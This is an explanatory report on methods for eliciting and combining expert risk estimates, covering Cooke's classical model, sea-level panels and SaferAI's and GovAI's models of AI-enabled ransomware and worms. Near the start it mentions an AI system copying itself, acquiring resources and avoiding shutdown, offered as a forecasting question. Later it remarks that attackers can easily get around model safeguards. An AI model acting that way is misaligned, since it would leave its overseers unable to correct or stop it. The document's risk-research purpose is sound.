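Longer discussions might bring together people who remain divided after short ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried about AI and 11, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. Over eight weeks they discussed the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible collapse.

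The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Estimates had also changed little over months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

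The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low wellbeing, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. So much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage and which outcomes count. A regulator setting limits for the next few years still has to consider timing, but knows to ask the experts about it.

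### Rules for a panel discussion

Asking for private estimates before and after the discussion has the most support. The successful student groups, the forecasting teams and the IDEA trial on the Great Barrier Reef all let people keep their own answers, but none of these studies tested the effect of this separately.

Organisers should ask for the evidence behind each estimate as well as the number. Each expert can list their main evidence in writing beforehand, and the facilitator can start with items that appear on only one list, so that useful facts don't go unmentioned. It also helps to say at the start who is an expert in what. In a 1995 follow-up to the student president experiment, groups that knew each member's expertise talked more about facts that only one member had.

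With enough experts, it's worth running two or more separate groups. SaferAI's Group A gave an estimate of 72% for the hardest task, and Group B gave 38%. With only one group, SaferAI couldn't have seen how much the estimate depended on who took part. Two or three people per group is too few, though, because one unusual member can account for the whole difference between groups.

The evidence for having senior people speak last, or for hiding who gave which estimate, comes from studies like the one with the bomber crews. Nobody seems to have tested either rule on an AI risk panel, but both take almost no effort. Appointing someone to argue against the majority is less promising. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people told to play devil's advocate, so organisers would do better to invite a real dissenter.

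There is no good reason to make a panel agree, because disagreements that remain after discussion may reflect real uncertainty. If the experts can't agree on a number for some part of the risk, the organisers should publish the competing estimates and the reasons for them, because readers tend to treat a missing estimate as zero.

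## Combining the experts' answers

Even a panel that publishes its disagreements needs a single probability or distribution to enter into the risk model. Suppose five experts have finished their discussion and put the chance of a disaster next year at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The organisers could report the mean, the median or the geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the product of the five answers):

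| Rule | Result | If the highest answer were 1% | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3% | 0.48% | 2.3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.31% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

If the disaster would cost €10 billion, the expected loss is €228 million with the mean and €30 million with the median, which differ by a factor of 7.6. In SaferAI's malware workshop, by comparison, no discussion changed a group's average by more than a factor of about 1.6.

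The choice of rule matters so much here because the answers span three orders of magnitude. The hospital panel's first estimates ranged only from 4% to 40%, so the three rules give closer results of 13.6%, 8% and 9.5%.

### When an outlier should count

The mean is the right choice if one of the five experts has the true probability and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the expert who said 10% adds two percentage points to the mean, which would be 2% even if the other four had all said zero. That is sensible if she may know of a route to disaster that the others haven't considered.

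The geometric mean works well when all the experts are estimating the same number and each is off by some random factor. If an answer is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors should cancel out. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers. One expert who writes "one in a million" without much thought cuts the result from 0.31% to 0.12%, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

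The median protects the result against a typing error or a misread question. It also does not reflect how far away the other answers are, so it would stay at 0.3% even if the two most worried experts both said 90%.

The organisers therefore need to find out why the outlier disagrees. If she misread the question, she can correct her answer. If she has an argument that the others can't refute, the mean is the better summary, because most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that she is right. The choice is harder if she says 10% because she isn't used to tiny probabilities, since her answer would dominate the mean for no good reason. Organisers should commit to a rule before seeing the answers, so that nobody can pick the mean to get an alarming number or the median to get a reassuring one.

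### Averaging distributions or percentiles

For a Monte Carlo simulation, organisers have to combine the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) point out that averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6. This is as narrow as either expert's range and lies outside both.

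Averaging the two experts' distributions weights them equally. The result has one hump between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 11, with a 90% range of about 0 to 11. This preserves the experts' disagreement, whereas averaging their percentiles produces a compromise that neither believes.

Some statisticians have nevertheless recommended averaging the experts' percentiles. This could work well if the experts are right about how uncertain to be and differ only through random error. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports how the method performed in 33 real panels on questions with known answers. In 18 of them, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the averaged ranges as a poor fit to the true values.

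Averaging the experts' distributions may also improve the best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. Over 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the distributions. However, a few huge answers can distort an average of medians. The study didn't test the median of the experts' medians, which is much easier to calculate than an averaged distribution and might have done just as well.

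### Cooke's classical model

The rules so far treat good and bad experts alike. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their performance, now known as the *classical model*. Experts answer the panel's main questions along with *seed questions* from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert usually gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

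These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers count the actual shares *s* and compare them with the expected shares *p*. For *M* seed questions, they calculate:

**2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]**

The result is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, so a higher score is better.

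Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and six of the true values fall outside her 90% ranges, three on each side. The other four split evenly about her medians. Her shares are 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, which gives:

**20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 15.0**

Under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, the probability of a value at least this large is 0.0018, or about 1 in 550. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) uses the same example and describes the score as of order 10⁻², but its formula gives 0.0018. The chi-square curve is only a rough approximation for ten questions. Calculated directly, the chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss six or more out of ten is about 1 in 6,800. Both calculations indicate that this expert's ranges are far too narrow.

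Experts don't score higher for making best guesses (medians) that are closer to the truth. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts with identical 90% ranges. One scores 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions. The other scores only 0.39 despite having four medians that are exactly right, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it. They therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores that are both well above 0.05.

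An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an *information score*. It measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over the plausible range. For a percentage, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, averaging the information score over all the seed questions. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, three experts might come out like this:

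| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.457 | 50.4% |
| B | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.449 | 49.6% |
| C | 0.0018 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

Even without a cutoff, Expert C would get only 0.4% of the weight. Calibration scores in a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving more precise answers.

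Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to choose the cutoff. Organisers can fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05, set it low enough to include everyone, or choose the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. The third option usually gives weight to only one or two experts. Cooke argues that the others still matter because their answers help set the plausible range and the report records their reasoning.

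### Does weighting work?

In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. A panel chosen for its credentials will therefore probably include many experts with unreliable ranges, which is a strong reason to at least test the panel members.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the seed questions used to set them, and their combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times as high. This test favours performance weights because they were fitted to the same questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also used cross-validation. With ten seed questions, they set the weights using eight and tested the result on the other two, then repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights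 still won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good, but their score was typically only 1.4 times as high.

An update by Cooke and colleagues gave a similar result, with performance weights ahead in 42 of 49 studies. On questions that hadn't influenced the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weights did better overall because their distributions were much more informative.

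Whether a narrower range is worth slightly worse calibration depends on what the estimate is for. An engineer choosing between two designs may accept that tradeoff if the range is half as wide. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a catastrophe may prefer the wider range, even though the classical model's combined score is higher for the narrower one.

Results also vary between subjects. Cooke's table of 58 studies includes three on subjects somewhat similar to AI misuse. On the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights had a much higher combined score than equal weights in panels on biological agents (0.45 against 0.10) and geopolitics (0.49 against 0.11), but a lower one in a panel on political violence (0.23 against 0.46). Weighting can't make a panel's combined answers well calibrated if all its members are badly calibrated. In a fourth panel, listed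 only as "Spain", the calibration score was about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights.

### The argument over validation

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first asked in 2008 whether performance weights would work on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on larger samples. They found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the sample to 40.

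Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave an example with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails, which the tester uses to predict the removed toss, then drops to 32%. Likewise, removing a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

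The bias is real, but the example is extreme because the two experts start exactly tied. Colson and Cooke also report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from those of the standard software. This discrepancy weakens the negative result, although much of the positive evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators.

Other statisticians have suggested that differences between experts may be mostly luck. An expert might do badly because she was tired or the seed questions happened not to suit her. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each seed question among a panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the median of the shuffled panels in about half the studies. It was higher in 42 of 49. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

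The shuffling test shows that some people are consistently better at answering seed questions. It can't show that they are also better at the questions the panel was set up to answer, because nobody learns those answers in time. Hanea and Nane call the link between the two one of the method's main assumptions, and say that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The assumption therefore looks safest when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones.

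### The ice-sheet panels

After the IPCC left faster ice flow out of its 2007 sea-level range, Bamber and Aspinall used the classical model to estimate it in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013). They invited 26 leading experts, and 13 completed surveys in both 2010 and 2012. The experts gave percentiles for how fast each of three ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100. The combined distribution implied that the ice sheets would add 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm.

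In surveys in 2010 and 2012, experts estimated the probability that recent ice loss was part of a long-term trend. With equal weights, their average was about 60% in both years. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. The choice of weights therefore changed the 2010 average by about 26 percentage points, more than the average changed between the surveys under either method.

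The weights rested on only four seed questions, which can hardly distinguish a good expert from a badly overconfident one. Bamber and Aspinall acknowledged that more would have been better. An expert whose ranges miss the true value on two of four questions, once too high and once too low, gets a respectable calibration score of 0.25 if the other two true values fall on either side of her medians. With the same miss rate on ten questions, and the misses and hits split as evenly as possible, she would score about 0.01.

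De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed the answers. They first kept the performance-weighted percentiles and changed only the method of fitting a curve through them, which raised the 95th percentile from 84 cm to 117 cm. The type of curve required a lowest possible value, which the experts had not given, and the choice of that value had a large effect on the upper end. They then used their own method, which gave all the experts equal weight and put the 95th percentile at 53 cm.

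In reply, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments*", argued that the 53 cm came from an unorthodox way of averaging percentiles, which usually gives overconfident results. They also corrected the critics' claim that the weights were based on the experts' ratings of their own expertise. These points address the lower estimate but not the higher one, which used the original study's own weighted percentiles. Bamber and colleagues accepted that other curves were possible and worth examining. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* also found that the choice of curve strongly affected the tails when modellers used expert estimates for Antarctica.

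De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary*, added that only five of the 13 experts had carried more than negligible weight. They also couldn't reproduce the published averages from the published answers. Their most useful complaint was that the experts had estimated yearly rates for separate ice sheets, while the headline result was a total over 90 years. The organisers therefore had to assume how the rates would grow and how the ice sheets would affect one another. Asking the experts for the total as well would have provided a simple check.

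The next elicitation partly fixed this. Bamber and four colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, estimated total contributions under two levels of warming. As *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* shows, the experts gave cumulative amounts instead of yearly rates, but still separately for snowfall, run-off and the discharge of ice into the sea. These were the results for 2100:

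| Warming by 2100 | Median contribution from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

When other causes were added, such as the expansion of warming water, the 90% range for total sea-level rise under high emissions extended above 2 metres. Allowing for dependence between the ice processes raised the estimates by about 15%.

The data that Cooke and colleagues analysed for this panel covered 20 experts and 16 seed questions, but the experts' weights were still unstable. When they recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions, eight experts got some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had no weight in some cases and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the general method but can't validate one particular set of weights, which is what a coastal planner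 has to use.

The IPCC's 2021 report kept the 2019 results out of its main sea-level projections and used them in a separate low-confidence projection, together with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the low-confidence projection for very high emissions an upper end of 1.61 metres, compared with 1.01 metres in the main one. Planners of a coastal nuclear plant could use the higher figure without everyone else having to treat it as being as well supported as the lower one. An AI regulator could likewise publish estimates based mainly on expert judgement alongside those with better evidence, and label them separately.

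### Seed questions for AI

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best ones ask experts to predict something in the same field as the real questions, with an answer that will be known soon after the workshop. Questions about unpublished facts in the same field and predictions in a neighbouring field are second best, and questions about unpublished facts in a neighbouring field are a last resort. A good seed question has the same format as the real ones and requires judgement instead of memory. Researchers traditionally use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 real questions.

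For the hospital scenario, organisers could draw on several sources:

| Source | Possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI assistance | What percentage of participants with AI will finish the task? | Few trials, and published results spread quickly |
| Benchmarks | What score will the best public model have on a named date? | Tests knowledge of AI progress more than of harm |
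| Incident counts | How many ransomware attacks will hospitals report to a national agency next quarter? | Many victims don't report, and few reports mention AI |
| Private records | What percentage of an insurer's hospital clients restored their data within a day last year? | Requires the insurer's cooperation |

Trial results are the closest match because they measure what AI adds to people's abilities. Organisers of a biology panel could have used the wet-lab trial this way before its results came out.

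Benchmarks are the easiest source of test questions because new scores appear often. Asking what a model will score on a fixed date is safer than asking when it will reach a given score, because it may not reach that score before the organisers need the answer. But an expert who predicts scores well may still misjudge how much a model helps a criminal, so weighting experts on benchmark questions alone would reward the wrong skill.

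Benchmark results also tend to differ from expectations together. The calibration score assumes that each seed question is an independent test, but one unexpectedly good model could break records on ten benchmarks at once. In the extreme case, where all ten results always rise and fall together, a perfectly calibrated expert would have a 10% chance of missing all ten and scoring practically zero. Ten benchmark questions may therefore contain little more information than two or three. A mixture of questions about benchmarks, incidents and trials would be a fairer test.

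Incident counts and private records are better for testing knowledge of the baseline. Very small counts cause trouble because, if an expert's median is one incident, the only sensible 5th percentile below it is zero. Organisers can avoid this by asking about a larger region or a longer period. They should also check whether any of the experts already know the answer. For example, AI companies could supply excellent questions from their records of misuse, but their staff would then have an unfair advantage.

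A panel that covers both hospital security and AI needs seed questions from each field. If each expert has one weight for both fields, someone who did well on the ransomware questions could dominate the estimates of what a new model can do. Separate panels avoid this, but each needs its own experts and seed questions.

The standard classical model also works only for quantities such as rates, costs and counts. A version exists for the probabilities of yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and researchers have rarely used it. Organisers could use the standard model for the success rate of repeated attacks on hospitals, but not directly for the five estimates of a single disaster's probability, which range from 0.01% to 10%.

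For most AI workshops, equal weights on the experts' full distributions are a sensible default. Organisers who can find at least ten varied seed questions should ask them and calculate the result with both equal weights and performance weights. Colson and Cooke suggest there may be reason to use equal weights if performance weights do better than equal weights only on the questions used to set them, and not in cross-validation.

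## A cyberattack scenario worked through with numbers

After combining a panel's answers, the organisers have to convert them into an expected loss. SaferAI did this for a ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In the scenario, the attackers are a criminal group of about ten professionals with resources of about $1 million. They target firms with 75 to 250 employees, annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and sound but basic defences. The group gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands a ransom, hoping for about $100,000 on average.

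### The baseline

No register of ransomware gangs exists, so SaferAI's researchers estimated the number of groups using a series of rough percentages. They assumed that about 700 "affiliates" carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger criminal operations, and that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 are interested in firms of this size (80 groups), that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data (32), and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10. More extreme percentages gave 1 and 40, which they used as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

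They estimated the number of attempts in two ways. Based on staff time, a group could manage about 150 a year. Working back from records of successful attacks gave about 350. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

Each attempt then has to get through every stage of a single AND gate. SaferAI took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Ten groups making 200 attempts each gives 2,000 attempts a year:

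| Stage | What the attackers achieve | Baseline chance | Attempts still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Entry to the network | 60% | 1,200 |
| Execution | Running their own code | 50% | 600 |
| Privilege escalation | Wider permissions | 70% | 420 |
| Lateral movement | Access to other machines | 65% | 273 |
| Impact | Encrypted files | 80% | 218 |
| Payment | A ransom | About 30% | 66 |

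About 11% of attempts therefore succeed technically, and about 3% earn a ransom. SaferAI didn't ask its panel about stages with a baseline of 85% or more, and including any such stages would lower the counts a little.

A victim has to repair its systems whether or not it pays the ransom. With a ransom of $100,000 and an invented recovery cost of $250,000, the 218 successful attacks would cost about $61 million a year.

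One expert reviewed each baseline, and SaferAI usually accepted the suggested changes. The researchers acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model may have anchored them to its numbers.

### Linking the estimates to benchmark tasks

SaferAI rejected most of the roughly two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks it looked at, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model do the marking. It kept two. Cybench is the set of hacking exercises from Murray and colleagues' malware workshop, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies paid outsiders to find. SaferAI matched each factor in the risk model to one of the two benchmarks and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts then estimated each factor for criminals with unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

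Some stages of the attack were poorly matched to their benchmark. For example, neither benchmark measures persuasion, but the experts had to use one of them to judge whether AI would get more victims to pay. This was one of the stages they disagreed about most. Some thought AI would help criminals write more convincing threats and find more damaging data. Others thought payment depended mainly on company policy and professional negotiators.

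AI models also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of in October 2025 was from OpenAI's o3, which had found five of the 47 flaws. In SaferAI's difficulty ranking, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks of the easiest 14 tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113. SaferAI therefore treated o3 as able to solve exactly those 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

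The human panel hadn't considered task 14, so SaferAI used the panel's answers for another task. The report's explanation ranks the substitute task 13th, but its list ranks it 16th. If the list is right, SaferAI should have used the third-easiest task under its rule, and the panel's estimate for 2025 models would probably have been lower.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The scenario has ten factors (the two quantities above, the six stages, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery), and each expert made estimates for five tasks per factor, or 50 in total. SaferAI used the four-step question and the IDEA protocol, so each expert made all 50 estimates twice, with a discussion led by superforecasters between the two rounds.

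The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Estimates of quantities varied more partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while an expert can predict that AI will create ten times as many ransomware groups. But the experts also had different theories. Some argued that the main barrier to becoming a ransomware criminal is gaining the trust of other criminals, which AI does little to help with. Others expected newcomers to use old ransomware code and work alone.

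A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they knew they were less sure. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. This suggests that panel members may mean quite different things by "90% confident", though it doesn't show who was right.

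### From ranges to an annual loss

SaferAI next fitted a curve to each estimate. For probabilities it used a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%. For quantities it used a PERT distribution, a related curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is:

**(a + 4m + b) / 6**

If we treat the baseline percentiles as absolute limits for simplicity, the number of groups has a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5, and the number of attempts per group has a mean of about 229. That makes about 3,100 attempts a year instead of 2,000, and raises the expected loss from $61 million to about $95 million. Multiplying the most likely values underestimates the expected loss because each quantity could be much higher than its most likely value but not much lower.

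For each draw in the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's curves. This keeps each person's views together, so an expert who expects many more groups *and* many more attempts will produce some very high totals. Three draws might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Groups | Attempts per group | Technical success | Cost per success | Annual loss |
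|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 | 8% | $200,000 | $14 million |
| 12 | 200 | 11% | $280,000 | $74 million |
| 30 | 350 | 14% | $400,000 | $588 million |

The mean of the three is $225 million, three times the middle value. SaferAI's results were similarly lopsided. When it used the human experts' estimates, the mean loss with AI was above the 75th percentile of the simulated losses. An official who sees only the mean might not realise that most of the simulated losses were well below it, while one who sees only the median would miss the possibility of a very large loss, which matters most.

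The spread of results represents uncertainty about the *average* annual loss, so it doesn't include chance variation from year to year. SaferAI also warns that experts find it hard to account for rare, extremely costly attacks when they estimate an average.

### Simulated experts and the other eight scenarios

SaferAI collected estimates from human experts for only this scenario. For the others, five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one round of estimates, and a cybersecurity expert checked the results for implausible values.

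On the ransomware scenario, where SaferAI could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, halving the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage would reduce the total to an eighth. In some places, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

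The lower figures aren't necessarily less accurate. Biology experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, and the ransomware panel could have made the same mistake. But some of the simulated answers were illogical, giving a smaller uplift for an AI model that could solve a harder task as well as all the easier ones.

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, AI at the October 2025 level raised the expected loss above the baseline, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Assuming an AI model that could solve every benchmark task raised the estimates significantly further. SaferAI found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four main factors (number of actors, attempts per actor, success rate and damage) accounted for most of the increase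 across the scenarios, and attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The personas' explanation was that current AI tools would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers. SaferAI identified a second cause in the shape of the estimates. For example, the baseline estimate of 10 groups, with limits of 1 and 40, has a mean of 13.5. If a persona's estimate with AI is 11 groups, with limits of 8 and 14, the best guess rises by 10% but the mean falls to 11, a drop of almost a fifth.

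SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggests using the results to compare risks and set priorities. Those comparisons also need care, because a defence ministry looking at the nine scenarios might conclude that AI-assisted espionage was a low priority when the apparent fall in risk could come largely from ranges that were too narrow.

### More than a year later

SaferAI based its "state of the art" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and OpenAI's o3, which had completed about an eighth of BountyBench by SaferAI's count. The BountyBench leaderboard was already out of date at the time. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that AI models then became far better at exploiting software flaws in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

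Users of SaferAI's model can partly allow for this by moving to a harder task on each benchmark, without reconvening the panel. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably now a better guide than those labelled "state of the art". They are also the least certain, because the experts had never seen an AI with those abilities. Once AI models can solve the hardest task on a benchmark, it can't measure further improvement, and SaferAI would need harder tests and a new round of estimates.

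The risk that AI adds depends on criminals' access to models as well as on how capable the models are. SaferAI assumed that every group had unrestricted use of the AI, because existing safeguards were easy enough to get around. If safeguards improve, it suggests multiplying the added risk by the probability of access. If only a quarter of groups could get unrestricted access, the added risk would fall by roughly three-quarters.

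### A different model for computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, studied worms that spread by themselves and encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Such attacks have been rare, but the two researchers estimate that in 2017 WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have done about $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because it contained an accidental off switch.

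They argue that the main obstacle to building such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without the user doing anything. Both 2017 attacks relied on exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency that April. Before 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers often released worms, which suggests some people would do so again if AI made it easy enough.

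With so few attacks, a rate of attempts per group would mean little. The model instead divides potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the probability that its members are *able* to launch a worm by the probability that at least one is *willing* to. If the result for class *i* is *pᵢ*, then:

**expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)] × damage per attack**

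Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of an attack by skilled individuals from 1% to 20%, while the other four classes together have a 5% chance. The overall chance of an attack rises from about 6% to 24%. If an attack does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage increases by about $1.8 billion a year.

Multiplying ability by willingness can understate the risk from large classes of actors. If a quarter of skilled individuals could build a worm and ten of them were willing to, the chance that at least one of the ten could build it would be 94%, assuming independence, but the formula would give 25%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to estimate the number of actors separately.

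GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute invited 33 people to a pilot survey. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave in mid-2025, but only four experts answered the second that winter. Participants read a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' estimates to avoid anchoring, and they didn't discuss their answers. They considered a world in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. By default, they assumed anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards.

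In that world, the median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times the baseline. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model gave a smaller increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion, partly because it counts only the first major attack. GovAI asked for the total as well as its parts, which gave it a useful check that SaferAI's panel didn't provide. The check isn't fully independent, because the same people contributed to both answers and the damage figure in the risk model was the authors' own.

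The participants disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. The median respondent thought that safeguards and a four-month head start for defenders would each reduce the risk compared with unrestricted release, but estimates of how much varied widely. Some pointed out that sophisticated attackers could get around safeguards, and others doubted that four months was long enough to fix the world's software.

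The survey's forecasts of AI progress already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level of capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI had reached that level when they published, because the public couldn't get a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they couldn't rule out that such a version would reach it. Their model also excludes worms that change their own code as they spread. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers have since built a prototype AI-driven worm that spread across a test network without human help.

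### Checking the model against real attacks

In the ransomware baseline, the number of groups has by far the widest range of the inputs above. Its high estimate is 40 times the low one, compared with about seven times for attempts per group. If AI made all five technical stages certain to succeed, the success rate would rise only about ninefold, from 11% to 100%, so the stages matter less than their central place in the model suggests. The number of attempts has no such limit. The model also leaves out some of the ways the inputs affect each other. Higher ransoms would attract more criminals, and heavy losses would push firms to improve their defences, but SaferAI holds defences constant.

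Existing records allow a rough check of the baseline. Ransomware groups claim about 600 to 800 victims a month, or some 8,000 a year. Applying SaferAI's shares for firm size, extortion method and way in (40%, 40% and 29%) leaves about 370 attacks a year by groups of all sizes. The model's estimate of 218 attacks by ten-person groups is of the same order of magnitude. Because the model uses the same three shares, this comparison mainly tests its overall scale.

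The figures for individual groups are less certain. The model implies about 22 successful attacks per group per year. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. If most affiliates were individuals, a ten-person group would have had about 33 victims a year, and the model's estimate looks reasonable. If most were ten-person groups, the estimate is about seven times too high. Police who seize a gang's records may be able to tell which is closer to the truth.

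Failed attacks would be even more informative, but criminals don't advertise them and victims often don't notice them. Insurers and the firms that investigate break-ins could count how many attacks stopped at each stage. According to the baseline, for example, 35% of the attacks that reach lateral movement should fail there. Their cost records could also replace guesses about recovery.

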